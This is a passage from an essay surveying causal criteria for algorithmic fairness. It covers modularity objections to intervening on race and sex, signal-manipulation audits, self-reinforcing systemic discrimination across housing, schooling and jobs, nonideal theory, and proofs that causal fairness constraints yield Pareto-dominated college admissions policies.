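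In the lending example, the jobless applicant from group 1 would have been more likely to repay as a member of group 0. Repayment therefore fails the new criterion, and this failure correctly indicates discrimination somewhere in the town. The approach also works well when the labels are decisions. The survey's running example is a music school whose records show whom earlier committees admitted, so a causal test of those labels tests those committees' decisions.

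A test on repayment works less well for a regulator auditing a lender. Suppose a town has two banks. One approves every applicant with a job. The other does the same for group 0 but turns away half the employed applicants from group 1. Whether an applicant would repay a loan is the same at either bank, so a test on repayment gives the same result for both. The regulator has to examine the banks' predictions or decisions.

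The statistical criteria would show that the second bank approves only 20 percent of group 1, compared with 40 percent at the first, but not how much of either bank's gap comes from the bank and how much from the employers. The criteria are also not justified here, because the survey recommends them for data free of discrimination, and this town's data are not. Tang and colleagues say that an analyst need not complete one stage of their procedure before starting the next, but starting the next stage early does not supply the missing causal information.

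According to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022), liability for discrimination typically depends on a "but-for" test, which asks whether a person would have received a different outcome if not for the protected characteristic. The paper adds a second test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different if the institution had not used the algorithm. This test compares the total effect of the protected attribute on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's output.

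Suppose that before the first bank adopted software that approves everyone with a job, its loan officers turned away a quarter of employed applicants from group 1. The officers approved 80 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1, so belonging to group 1 lowered the chance of approval by 50 percentage points. With the software, it lowers the chance by 40 points, because the software removed the officers' contribution but not the employers'. A causal analysis of repayment could not produce either figure.

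The strategy in the last row of the table is right for this purpose. The regulator needs a graph that shows both how group membership affects applicants' circumstances in the real world and how the software turns those circumstances into a prediction. The regulator can often test the second part directly by submitting altered applications and comparing the results, but the first part still requires a model of the town. A regulator deciding whether to fine the bank needs to know what the bank did, and the second part shows this even though it reveals little about why people default.

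### Can sex be changed on its own?

Interventions presume modularity, which means that changing one variable leaves the equations of the others as they were. In the usual graph of the Berkeley admissions data, there are two equations:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To find the direct effect of sex on admission to the mathematics department, the analyst imagines making everyone apply there, then compares the admission rate with every form marked "male" to the rate with every form marked "female". The function g must stay the same throughout. If a change in who applies also changed how the department treats men and women, the calculation would use the wrong g.

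*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that sex and race violate this assumption. It distinguishes causal relations from constitutive ones. A thrown rock causes a window to break; the rock and the window exist independently, and the throw comes before the break. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, and knowing how water behaves is little help in predicting how the ion will behave.

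Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. Imagine a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Under modularity, all Catholics could start attending synagogue on Saturdays, and being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have all its other effects. They reject this because such practices are part of what Catholicism is. Their objection applies only when the practice changes for the group as a whole, since an individual Catholic who skips Mass doesn't change the religion.

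They make the same argument about sex as a social status. In their view, part of what it means to be a man or a woman is that people see math as "a male-y thing" and that more men apply to study it. Changing f would therefore change g. If women applied as often as men, sex would no longer have the same meaning, and there would be no reason to expect admissions committees to respond to it as they do now.

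The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised a similar objection with the example of a carburettor whose equations can't be changed one at a time. Judea Pearl answered that an intervention can be well defined in a model even if nobody has the tools to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that even with the tools, an intervention on a social category can turn it into a different category, and that the model contains no information about how the new one would behave.

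Their other argument concerns why discrimination is wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unkind and irrational, but not wrong in the same way as rejecting women. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a type. So the patterns that a causal graph shows as indirect effects of sex make the direct effect discriminatory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that separating direct from indirect effects has little moral or metaphysical justification. This would undermine much of the previous section, where an analyst blocks one path from A and accepts another.

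The argument is strongest against hypothetical interventions that change a whole society, such as having equal numbers of women and men apply to every department. Even with these interventions, some of the dependence between f and g may be ordinary causation. If committees expect mathematicians to be men because most of those they have met were men, a modeler can add the share of men in the field as another cause of the committees' behaviour. The model's predictions then depend less on whether such expectations are part of what sex is, though this does not answer the claim that they are.

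The argument is weaker against a change to one person's application, because such a change leaves society as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also do not yet have a working alternative. They propose "constitutive diagrams", which would show the social facts that make up a category, so that an analyst could ask how the category's meaning would change if those facts changed. They set aside how to establish that a fact is constitutive, and a regulator would still need a moral theory to judge a particular bank using such a diagram.

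### Changing what the decision maker perceives

Researchers have long tested for discrimination without changing anyone's race. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names, and found that the names affected how many applicants were called back. They chose the names from birth records, then surveyed people about them and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American but were not perceived that way by respondents.

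Greiner and Rubin interpret the cause under study as the employer's perception of race rather than race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) agrees that this is partly right but argues that perceived race can't simply replace race in a causal graph. For example, a graph might show race affecting hiring both directly and through qualifications, because earlier discrimination denied some candidates the chance to acquire them. The current employer's perception might explain the direct effect, but it can't explain why a candidate arrived with fewer qualifications.

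Weinberger proposes keeping three variables: the category, a signal of it, and the outcome. The experimenter changes the signal from the value it would normally have for one category to the value it would have for another. This differs from an ordinary intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes. A name on a résumé matters only because names are associated with race outside the experiment, so the experimenter has to choose names that reflect this association.

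The category can be a social construct and still be distinct from its signals. For example, society decides that an authentic painting is worth far more than an indistinguishable forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an authentic painting to measure the effect on its price, but a dealer could list an authentic painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

Weinberger also uses one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples to argue against the claim that social construction rules out such tests. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied the effects of capes would fail to understand royalty. Weinberger accepts this, but replies that giving a commoner a cape is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals and commoners differently on the pavement.

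Some situations contain too many signals for this to work. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a woman playing Donald Trump and a man playing Hillary Clinton, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. People judge a smile differently in a man and in a woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. That makes it hard to treat the audience's reaction as evidence that Clinton had not suffered from discrimination. Once experimenters start adjusting everything that the audience interprets through gender, it is hard to know where to stop. Weinberger concludes that when the list of signals is open-ended, the claim that gender caused the treatment has no clear causal interpretation. An in-person job interview can have the same problem, since an employer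 may find a joke inappropriate only when a Black candidate tells it.

Software is closer to the résumé than to the debate because a lending model has a fixed list of inputs, and an auditor can change any of them while holding the rest constant. The auditor must still decide which inputs count as signals of race and which as legitimate qualifications. Weinberger acknowledges that qualifications can carry information about race too, and that excluding them from the test rests on a normative assumption. The method also provides no way to separate the effects of race from those of class.

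### Disadvantage that comes before the decision

Tests of perception measure discrimination at a particular decision. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, make this precise for prosecutors, who read a police report on an arrested person and decide whether to bring charges. The quantity they estimate is

E[D(Black) − D(white) | arrested]

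D(Black) is 1 if the prosecutor would charge the person when the report leads the prosecutor to perceive them as Black, and 0 otherwise. D(white) is the corresponding decision when the prosecutor perceives them as white.

Critics had argued that such studies are unreliable if the police discriminate in choosing whom to arrest, because the sample then depends on race. Gaebler and colleagues answer that the arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. A researcher can therefore estimate the prosecutor's discrimination from data on arrested people alone, even if the arrests were discriminatory. The main condition is that, among arrested people with the same recorded features, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description of the person's race. This condition would fail if, for example, prosecutors read witness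 statements that the researcher never saw, and such statements were more common in white people's cases.

The estimate leaves out whatever happened before the file reached the prosecutor. Suppose 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people behave identically, but the police arrest 100 of the Black people and 50 of the white people. If prosecutors charge 60 percent of those arrested in each group, and would decide the same way whatever race the report gave, the estimated effect is zero even though 60 Black people and 30 white people are charged. The estimated effect would also be zero for our first bank. It approves anyone with a job, so changing the group on an application wouldn't change the decision, but its approval rates are still 80 and 40 percent.

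Gaebler and colleagues connect their measure to the legal notion of disparate treatment and acknowledge its limits. Problems arise when people treat it as a measure of discrimination in general. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* criticizes researchers, including Gaebler and colleagues, for using terms such as "racial discrimination" interchangeably with the causal effect of perceived race.

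Investigators can recover part of what is missing by testing earlier decisions too. In the bank's town, a résumé experiment would expose the biased employers. But some disadvantages don't result from such decisions. A child whose grandparents could not buy a house may inherit less money, even if no one perceives the child's race. Weinberger likewise accepts that broad patterns of discrimination do not reduce to the actions of particular agents or institutions.

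### Coarse and fine descriptions

Another reply keeps race or sex itself in the model, as a coarse description of many finer features. It uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one. Suppose Z stands for the detailed features that make up a social category, such as ancestry, name, dress and the neighbourhood a person comes from. A rule τ assigns each combination of features z to a category τ(z). The category A has a well-defined effect on a decision if

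P(D | do(Z = z)) = P(D | do(Z = z′)) whenever τ(z) = τ(z′)

Any two sets of features that count as the same category must lead to the same chance of approval. The analyst can then talk about setting A to a value without specifying which set of features produces that value.

On this approach, the variable A includes the constituents of the category, so no arrows run from A to them. Modularity has to hold between A and the other variables in the coarse model, but not between A and its constituents. In another of Kohler-Hausmann's examples, which Weinberger discusses, a man and a woman attend a job interview in the same dress. This is a poor test of sex discrimination because it changes sex while keeping clothing fixed. If conventional clothing is a constituent of sex, an intervention on sex also changes clothing.

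The condition can fail. Suppose a lender approves 65 percent of group 1 applicants from the north of a city and 50 percent of otherwise identical ones from the south. If neighbourhood is among the constituents, membership of group 1 has no single effect on approval. The analyst must divide the category further or choose how to average over the neighbourhoods, and that choice can change the resulting effect.

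Abstraction lets us say that race or sex caused a decision while accepting that each consists of many social facts. It also shows where people disagree, though it doesn't determine who is right. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that at Berkeley, the gap between men's and women's admission rates vanished within departments. An analyst who treats department choice as an effect of sex can hold it fixed and find almost no direct effect. If department choice is instead a constituent of sex, it can't be held fixed while sex changes, so the whole gap counts as an effect of sex on admission, provided nothing else explains it.

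The same choice determines whether earlier disadvantage counts against a decision maker. If a regulator regards worse job prospects as part of what it means to belong to group 1 in the bank's town, then belonging to group 1 lowers the chance of approval by 40 points, and the bank acts on group membership whenever it considers employment. If the regulator regards those prospects as a consequence of belonging to group 1, the bank still rejects the same people, but it responds only to employment, and group membership has no direct effect on approval.

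## Why changing a causal graph once does not end discrimination in a social system

Suppose an analyst has the right graph, has settled what race or sex stands for in it, and has found the arrow that carries discrimination. Removing that arrow may still leave the disparity where it was. Tang and colleagues make this point in their case for working with the data generating process. Social change is gradual, they write, and a fair solution is not a matter of "simply removing an edge in the causal graph" or of intervening once and for all. They give their reasons in only a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs:

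1. A decision maker controls its own decision rule and little else.
2. Mechanisms outside that rule produce the disparity.
3. Those mechanisms change slowly and sustain one another.
4. Therefore, deleting an arrow in the model, or intervening once in the world, does not remove the disparity.

The conclusion covers both editing the model and intervening once in the world. Deleting an arrow in the model changes only what the analyst calculates, and premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the disparity survives. For example, when a bank corrects its forecasts for biased hiring, employers go on hiring as before. A one-off intervention in the world, such as a year in which every employer hires fairly, does act on the mechanism, and only premise 3 gives a reason to expect the disparity to persist afterwards.

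The first two premises don't hold everywhere. In the previous section, one bank turned away half the employed applicants from group 1. Its own rule caused part of the gap in approvals, and it could immediately cut that gap from 60 points to 40 by changing the rule. The argument concerns the remaining 40 points, which come from the employers. In Tang and colleagues' example of a music school, the admissions committee can't equalize careers by itself, because how students fare in later life also depends on their backgrounds and on public investment in the education of particular groups.

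Economists have begun to measure direct and systemic discrimination separately. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) defines the direct part as the direct effect of group identity on a decision, and the systemic part as the contribution of discrimination in other decisions. For example, if the police discriminate against a group, its members will have more criminal records, and an employer who applies the same rule about records to everyone will hire fewer of its equally qualified members. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes the systemic part as total discrimination minus the expected direct part.

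In a field experiment, Bohren and colleagues found that racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, and experience greatly improved a worker's later prospects. As a hypothetical example, suppose first employers hire 40 percent of group 0 and 20 percent of group 1. Later employers ignore group membership and hire 60 percent of people with experience and 20 percent of people without. They will hire 36 percent of group 0 and 28 percent of group 1, an 8-point gap that comes entirely from the first round of hiring.

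In this example, first jobs influence later ones, but not the reverse. If the first employers stopped discriminating, the gap would vanish among new workers even if later employers did nothing. Premise 3 therefore has to be that earlier disparities lead to later ones and that the later ones help keep the earlier ones going.

### How disparities sustain one another

Tang and colleagues say that change has to happen at the level of the system, and their example is opportunity hoarding, a term from the sociologist Charles Tilly. A group hoards opportunities when it controls a valuable resource and keeps outsiders away from it. Tilly's *How to Hoard Opportunities* (1998) illustrates this with chain migration, in which migrants help others from home follow them. The network may come to hold certain occupations and lines of business and exclude everyone else.

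In *Metatheoretical Foundations of Charles Tilly's Durable Inequality*, Wright (1999) reconstructs Tilly's explanation of why inequality between social categories lasts. People who hoard opportunities, or who profit from others' work without paying its full value, need to know whom to trust and whom to exclude. Categories such as black and white, or citizen and foreigner, give them an easy way to decide. Other organizations then copy the arrangement, and people, including those it harms, build their daily routines around it. An organization that drops the category still has to deal with others that use it.

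Wright also notes an opposing force, which is that a shared category makes it easier for the excluded to organize. He praises the book for making causal claims definite enough that they could be wrong. For example, Tilly claims that organizations built on categorical inequality crowd out other kinds because they bring their dominant members greater returns.

Tilly's account begins inside organizations, while Reskin (2012), in *The Race Discrimination System*, examines connections between areas of life in the United States, such as housing, schooling, work, credit, health and criminal justice. She defines a discrimination system as a set of connected domains in which disparities consistently favour certain groups, disparities in one domain reinforce those in others, and discrimination is one source of the disparities. Where a family lives largely determines which school its children attend.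 Schooling affects employment, and employment affects credit and housing. A prison sentence lowers a person's later chances in most of these domains.

Reskin gives three reasons why such a system is hard to change:

- Feedback from the other domains counteracts pressure on any one of them.
- Several mechanisms do the same work, so when reformers eliminate some, others take their place.
- The groups that benefit have a stake in keeping the system.

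American history offers a grim example of the second reason. After the Civil War, Congress abolished slavery and gave Black Americans born in the country the rights of citizens. Once the federal government withdrew from the South, the southern states passed black codes, took the vote away from Black Americans and imposed segregation.

In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson focuses on segregation, which, according to the Jesuit Social Research Institute's summary of the book, blocks Black Americans' access to economic opportunities, causes stigma and discrimination, and obstructs democratic communication and accountability. Stricter enforcement of anti-discrimination law is therefore insufficient, because it leaves segregation in place to keep producing discrimination and the other harms.

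These writers agree that the mechanisms support one another but disagree about which matter most. Tilly argues that reducing racist attitudes would have relatively little effect on lasting inequality, while new forms of organization would have a large one. Reskin gives beliefs a much larger role. She argues that disparities across so many domains shape how people perceive Black Americans, and that those perceptions widen the disparities in each domain. Anderson proposes integration as the remedy, but Merry, in a review of her book, calls it an ideal with unusually disappointing results. An essay in the Furman Center's *The Dream Revisited* doubts that less discrimination in the housing market would do much to reduce segregation. It attributes the harm to sustained disinvestment and punitive policy in Black neighbourhoods, not to a lack of contact with white people.

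The evidence for premise 3 is stronger on whether the links exist than on how strong they are. Reskin cites research on many pairs of domains, but how quickly a disparity would return after an intervention depends on the combined size of all the effects, which she does not estimate. Everything she reports about housing and schools could be true even if the whole loop is too weak to sustain itself.

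### Housing, schooling and jobs

A constructed illustration shows why the strength matters. Two groups differ by 10 points in housing, in schooling and in jobs. In each round, every gap keeps 0.6 of its size and gains 0.4 of the size of another gap:

new housing gap = 0.6 × housing gap + 0.4 × jobs gap

new schooling gap = 0.6 × schooling gap + 0.4 × housing gap

new jobs gap = 0.6 × jobs gap + 0.4 × schooling gap

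Left alone, all three gaps stay at 10 forever.

Standard causal graphs can't contain such a loop, as Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out. An analyst can get around this by drawing each gap once per round, with arrows from one round to the next. But then "the arrow from schooling to jobs" is really a long series of arrows, and removing one of them is not the same as removing them all. The table gives the gaps five rounds after various changes:

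| Change | Jobs | Housing | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| An analyst corrects a forecast for the jobs gap | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Someone resets the jobs gap to 0 once | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Schooling stops affecting jobs for one round | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Schooling stops affecting jobs for good | 0.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| The same, but employers go by address instead | 10 | 10 | 10 |

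Correcting the forecast does not change any of the gaps because no arrow runs from the forecast to them. Resetting the jobs gap reduces the total of the three gaps from 30 to 20. The equations redistribute this total without changing it, so each gap settles near 6.7. The jobs gap reopens because schooling and housing had not changed, but a third of the total disparity is gone for good. In this model, resetting all three gaps at once would end the disparity permanently because no gap would remain to recreate the others.

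Permanently removing schooling's effect on jobs breaks the loop. The jobs gap shrinks first, then housing, then schooling, and eventually all three approach zero. In the last row, employers who are no longer allowed to consider schooling look at addresses instead. Each round then adds 0.4 of the housing gap to the jobs gap, which creates a new loop between housing and jobs, and the reform achieves nothing. This is Reskin's point about replacement, though a partial replacement would undo only part of the reform. If addresses had half the effect that schooling used to have, the gaps after five rounds would be 4.6 in jobs, 6.5 in housing and 8.4 in schooling.

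A lasting change to a real mechanism can therefore achieve what a one-off reset or an edit to a predictor cannot. But sometimes the predictor is itself the mechanism. If every employer in the country screened applicants with the same software, and the software stopped passing on the schooling gap, that edit would remove the arrow from schooling to jobs. If only one employer with a twentieth of the jobs made the change, schooling's effect on jobs would fall from 0.4 to 0.38, and after five rounds the gaps would still be 9.5, 9.7 and 9.8. Premise 1 therefore holds to varying degrees, and it is weakest for a government, a dominant employer or a company whose software most of an industry uses.

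The persistence in the first row depends on the two weights adding up to exactly 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, every gap would shrink by a tenth in each round without any intervention, to 3.5 after ten rounds. McMillon (2024), in *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"*, studies this kind of fading formally. In that model, an inequity x that nothing amplifies evolves as

x(t) = δ x(t − 1) + ε(t)

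where δ lies between 0 and 1 and ε is a random shock that averages zero, so the expected inequity dies away. McMillon proves that spillover from one domain to another enlarges inequities for a time but cannot, by itself, keep them going in the long run. The same happens in the illustration once the loop is broken and only a chain from jobs to housing to schooling remains.

Premise 3 therefore holds only if there is a strong loop or a continuing source of new discrimination, which McMillon's model leaves out for simplicity. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, but new discrimination adds 1 point to every gap in each round. The gaps again stay at 10, and resetting all three at once no longer works, because they return to 6.5 after ten rounds. Gaps can also fade very slowly. McMillon cites research by Derenoncourt and colleagues which found that the racial wealth gap in the United States would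 take more than 200 years to close even if both groups could build wealth under equal, favourable conditions.

McMillon concludes that the links that spread a disadvantage also spread the benefits of removing it, a point that Reskin's account might lead one to miss. Where employers care a lot about criminal records, preventing unjust arrests and convictions will greatly improve employment. In the illustration, the loop that brought the jobs gap back after the reset also lowered the other two gaps. A reformer can also weaken the link by getting employers to care less about records. McMillon distinguishes this from "Ban-the-Box" rules, which restrict what employers know. An employer who cares as much as before but can't see the record has a reason to guess at it from other information.

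### Reforms that changed one mechanism

Disparities have fallen after reformers changed particular mechanisms, and Reskin's article contains the best examples. Between 1964 and 1972, the US government outlawed race discrimination in employment, education, credit, mortgages, voting and public accommodations. The gaps between Black and white Americans in earnings and educational attainment narrowed, and occupational and school segregation declined. But by the end of the 1970s, progress had stalled, and some of the gains were later lost.

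Reskin argues that progress stalled partly because the laws were piecemeal, which let the domains keep reinforcing one another. But she also reports that the agencies were underfunded, lawbreakers faced few sanctions, victims had to bring the complaints, and judges grew less sympathetic. Weak enforcement would slow progress even if housing, schools and jobs had no effect on one another. In the illustration, it would restore part of the arrow that the law had cut. The history shows that legal change can narrow large gaps within a couple of decades, but it is much less clear evidence that feedback between domains stopped the progress.

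School desegregation has a similar history. Court-ordered busing reduced school segregation after 1970, but the trend had reversed by 1989. Federal judges ended busing orders, and in 2007 the Supreme Court struck down race-based assignment plans that Seattle and Louisville had adopted voluntarily. Reskin notes that racial gaps in reading and mathematics scores were smallest in the late 1980s, roughly when schools were most integrated. The timing is consistent with integration having helped, but other changes in the same years could also explain it. She also reports, using data up to about 2010, that the racial pay gap had grown since 1996, occupational segregation was as high in 2009 as in 2000, and Black workers were unemployed at twice the rate of white workers.

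The US Army is Reskin's example of a successful attack on discrimination in every domain at once. It banned race-based treatment, backed the ban with sanctions and promoted a culture that rewarded ability and rank. An army decides its members' pay, promotion and discipline, and often where they live, so it controls far more of the relevant mechanisms than a bank does. The US Army's success is a reason to reject premise 1 for armies, but it offers little guidance to a lender.

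Reskin allows that changing one mechanism may work, because most systems have leverage points, parts on which the rest depend. Her example is the dry land east of the Rocky Mountains, where farmers could grow little except grasses such as wheat until the government built dams and irrigation ditches. The arrow from schooling to jobs is a leverage point in the constructed illustration. First jobs may be one in the labour market that Bohren and colleagues studied, where early discrimination denies workers the experience that later employers reward.

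So the fourth step of the argument is too strong if it means that no single intervention ever works. It holds for edits that change a model but not the real mechanisms it represents. Whether an intervention in the world works depends on how long it lasts, how strongly the other domains feed back, and whether another mechanism replaces the one it changed.

### What a fair predictor is for

A defender of causal constraints can reply that nobody expected a fair predictor to reform society. A court that stops a bank from rejecting qualified applicants because of their race has done something worthwhile even if the town's wealth gap never closes, since the applicants have a claim to fair treatment now. This reply succeeds as a defence of the constraints. The argument from limited control shows that the constraints do not remove the causes of a disparity, but it does not settle whether a decision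 maker should adopt them anyway.

The reply works less well for people who promise more. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, quote the hiring platform Pymetrics describing its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. They worry that companies use such metrics as certificates to deflect criticism, and they partly blame researchers for calling the metrics definitions of fairness.

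### Ideal and nonideal theory

Fazelpour and Lipton trace the trouble to *ideal theory*, a familiar method in political philosophy. Ideal theorists start by describing a perfectly just society, then use it as a target and as a standard for measuring injustice. John Rawls's difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, is an ideal principle. *Nonideal* theorists start from an injustice that people complain of, look for its causes, and ask who is able, and who is obliged, to change them. Fazelpour and Lipton take much of their account from Anderson, who works this way.

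They regard most research on algorithmic fairness as small-scale ideal theory. The researcher picks an ideal, such as a world in which group membership makes no difference, defines a metric for how far the present world is from it, and adjusts the algorithm to reduce that distance. Nabi and Shpitser's search for the "fair world" closest to the real one, described earlier, fits this pattern.

The same distance from the ideal can have different causes. In American higher education, the representation of both Asian and Black students relative to white students violates demographic parity. Fazelpour and Lipton observe that the disparity for Asian students, which appears to favour them, arose despite a history of discrimination, while the disparity for Black students arose because of one. If we compare only admission rates, both count as departures from the ideal that need the same kind of correction.

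Reducing the distance can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Lipton and others tested methods that must admit men and women at equal rates without using gender in the decision. On data from a graduate programme in computer science, such a method used the applicant's subfield as a stand-in for gender. It favoured applicants in fields that more women chose, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those in machine learning. This hurt women who had applied to the male-dominated fields, where the programme most needed them.

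A bank in a town of biased employers needs to know what to do when others act unjustly, but ideal theory commonly assumes that nearly everyone acts justly. Causal criteria help only partly. If group membership affects schooling and schooling affects hiring, a path-specific effect may measure how large the influence is, but it does not determine how much of the remedy is the employer's responsibility and how much is the schools'. Fazelpour and Lipton say that causal fairness research lacks both a theory of how to divide this responsibility and an account of how a proposed correction would affect the social system.

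This perspective changes how one interprets the conflicts between fairness criteria. The bank in the first section couldn't satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds unless its approvals were unrelated to repayment. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude from such results that no decision maker acting alone can end every disparity at once, because each sets only its own predictions, while the other variables come from an unjust society with many decision makers. This conclusion is close to premise 1 and more modest than the one some people draw, that fairness is impossible.

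They also criticize researchers for evaluating their corrections *locally*, by the statistics of one model, and *statically*, without following the effects over time. The three-domain illustration shows what a static evaluation can miss. One round after the change, the three gaps add up to 20 if someone has reset the jobs gap and 26 if schooling has permanently stopped affecting jobs. A policymaker who measures distance from equality at that point will choose the reset. But the permanent change lowers the total to 18 by the third round and 11 by the fifth, while the total after the reset is still 20.

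Nonideal theory still uses ideals. Fazelpour and Lipton follow Anderson in treating them as hypotheses about what would solve a problem, which people should revise if they fail in practice. They also accept that parity metrics can help spot disparities worth investigating. Someone must still judge which disparities are unjust, and Fazelpour and Lipton offer no procedure for this beyond careful human thought about the particular case.

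Anyone who works with the data generating process faces the same difficulty. A bank that chooses the lending rule predicted to leave the smallest gap in ten years is still measuring distance from equality, but at a later date. This answers the complaint about static evaluation, but the bank must still explain why it is responsible for closing the gap and what it owes the applicants it refuses in the meantime.

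## What causal constraints cost in a model of college admissions

A college that adopts a causal constraint rules out admissions policies that might have served its aims better. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues simulate a college that wants its students to graduate and also wants more students from a disadvantaged group. Under each causal criterion they test, the college ends up with fewer graduates and fewer students from that group than it could have had. Two of the criteria force it to admit students by lottery.

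### The simulated college

There are 100,000 applicants, a third of them in group 1, and the college has places for half. Group membership A affects an applicant's educational opportunities E. Opportunities affect academic preparation M, and both affect the test score T:

E = 1 − A + noise

M = E + noise

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + (E × M) + (7 × noise)

Each noise term is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution. Scores average 60 in group 0 and 51 in group 1. The college sees only an applicant's group and score.

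Graduation depends on preparation and on the college's decision. Rejected applicants can still graduate, since other colleges may take them. An applicant with M = 0, the average in group 1, has a 50 percent chance of graduating if admitted and a 38 percent chance if rejected. With M = 1, the average in group 0, the chances are 73 percent if admitted and 62 percent if rejected.

For each student it admits, the college receives a utility of

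u = P(the student graduates if admitted | A, T) + λA

The number λ is a bonus for admitting someone from group 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues set it to 1/4, so the college would accept a graduation chance 25 percentage points lower to admit a student from that group. For each criterion, they then compute the policy with the highest total utility among those that satisfy it.

### Criteria based on what admission would achieve

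Counterfactual and path-specific fairness, defined earlier, limit the effect of the protected attribute on the decision. A second family of criteria concerns what would happen to applicants under alternative decisions. Let Y(1) be 1 if an applicant would graduate after being admitted, and let Y(0) be 1 if they would graduate after being rejected.

*Counterfactual predictive parity* looks at rejected applicants. The share who would have graduated if admitted must be the same in both groups:

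P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0, D = 0) = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1, D = 0)

*Counterfactual equalized odds* requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not:

P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y(1) = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y(1) = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

*Conditional principal fairness* uses both potential outcomes, and may also use some recorded features W:

P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y(0), Y(1), W) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y(0), Y(1), W)

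Of 100 applicants with M = 0, about 38 would graduate whatever the college decides, 12 would graduate only if it admits them, and 50 would not graduate in either case. Counterfactual equalized odds puts the 38 and the 12 together, because all of them would graduate if admitted. Principal fairness compares each of these three types separately with the same type in the other group.

### Why the constrained policies are dominated

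One policy strongly Pareto dominates another if everyone in a given set of decision makers prefers it. Here the set includes people with every value of λ from zero up, from those who care only about graduation to those who care a great deal about diversity. They all prefer a policy that yields both more graduates and more students from group 1. In the simulation, such an alternative exists for every constrained policy.

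This definition does not take applicants' own preferences into account. An applicant with a very low score has a 50 percent chance of admission under a lottery and none under a policy that selects by score, so they would prefer the lottery even though it is dominated.

The constraints lead to dominated policies because an undominated policy leaves the college little to adjust. Within each group, an undominated policy admits everyone whose chance of graduating is above some cutoff. If it passed over a stronger applicant for a weaker one from the same group, swapping them would produce more graduates without affecting diversity. With two groups, the college has two cutoffs, and if it fills all its places, choosing one determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds adds two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not. The college can set its one free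 cutoff to meet the first condition, but the second will then hold only by coincidence.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The result also covers counterfactual fairness, which is a special case of path-specific fairness.

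"Almost every" has a technical meaning. If applicants come in only three kinds, a distribution is three proportions that add up to 1, and all such distributions together form a triangle. The exceptions to the theorem take up no area in the triangle, like a line drawn across it. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a theory called prevalence to extend this idea to continuous features, where the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions. The theorem does not give the size of the loss. A policy is dominated whether it loses the college one graduate and one student from group 1 or thousands of each.

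The theorem also assumes that utilities vary continuously, so that no sizeable share of applicants are exactly tied. If many are tied at the cutoff, the college can choose among them in a way that satisfies the criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues construct a case in which half the applicants are tied and an undominated policy satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, and this remains true under small changes to the distribution. A college that grades applicants on a coarse scale might have similar freedom to choose among tied applicants.

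Because counterfactual predictive parity imposes only one condition, an undominated policy can sometimes satisfy it, but none can in this simulation. A college that values diversity, or is indifferent to it, never sets a higher cutoff for group 1 than for group 0. Group 0 also has better graduation prospects overall, so its rejected applicants would have graduated at a higher rate than those from group 1. To equalize these rates, the college would have to reject stronger applicants from group 1 while accepting weaker ones from group 0. The paper proves that this happens whenever the graduation chances in the two groups follow beta distributions of a certain kind, with a lower average in group 1.

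### How admission becomes a lottery

Theorem 2 concerns criteria that limit the effect of A on the decision, such as counterfactual fairness. Suppose for simplicity that the test has only two scores, high and low, and let d(A, T) be the probability of admission for an applicant from group A with score T.

1. Find the applicants with the highest probability of admission. Say they are high scorers from group 0, with probability 0.8.
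2. Ask how they would have scored as members of group 1. Say 70 percent would still have scored high and 30 percent would have scored low.
3. Counterfactual fairness requires their probability to equal the average over these counterfactual selves: 0.8 = 0.7 × d(1, high) + 0.3 × d(1, low).
4. Neither probability on the right can be above 0.8, because 0.8 is the highest there is. Their average can be 0.8 only if both are 0.8.
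5. Low scorers from group 0 must also have the average probability of their counterfactual selves, who all belong to group 1. That average is 0.8 too.

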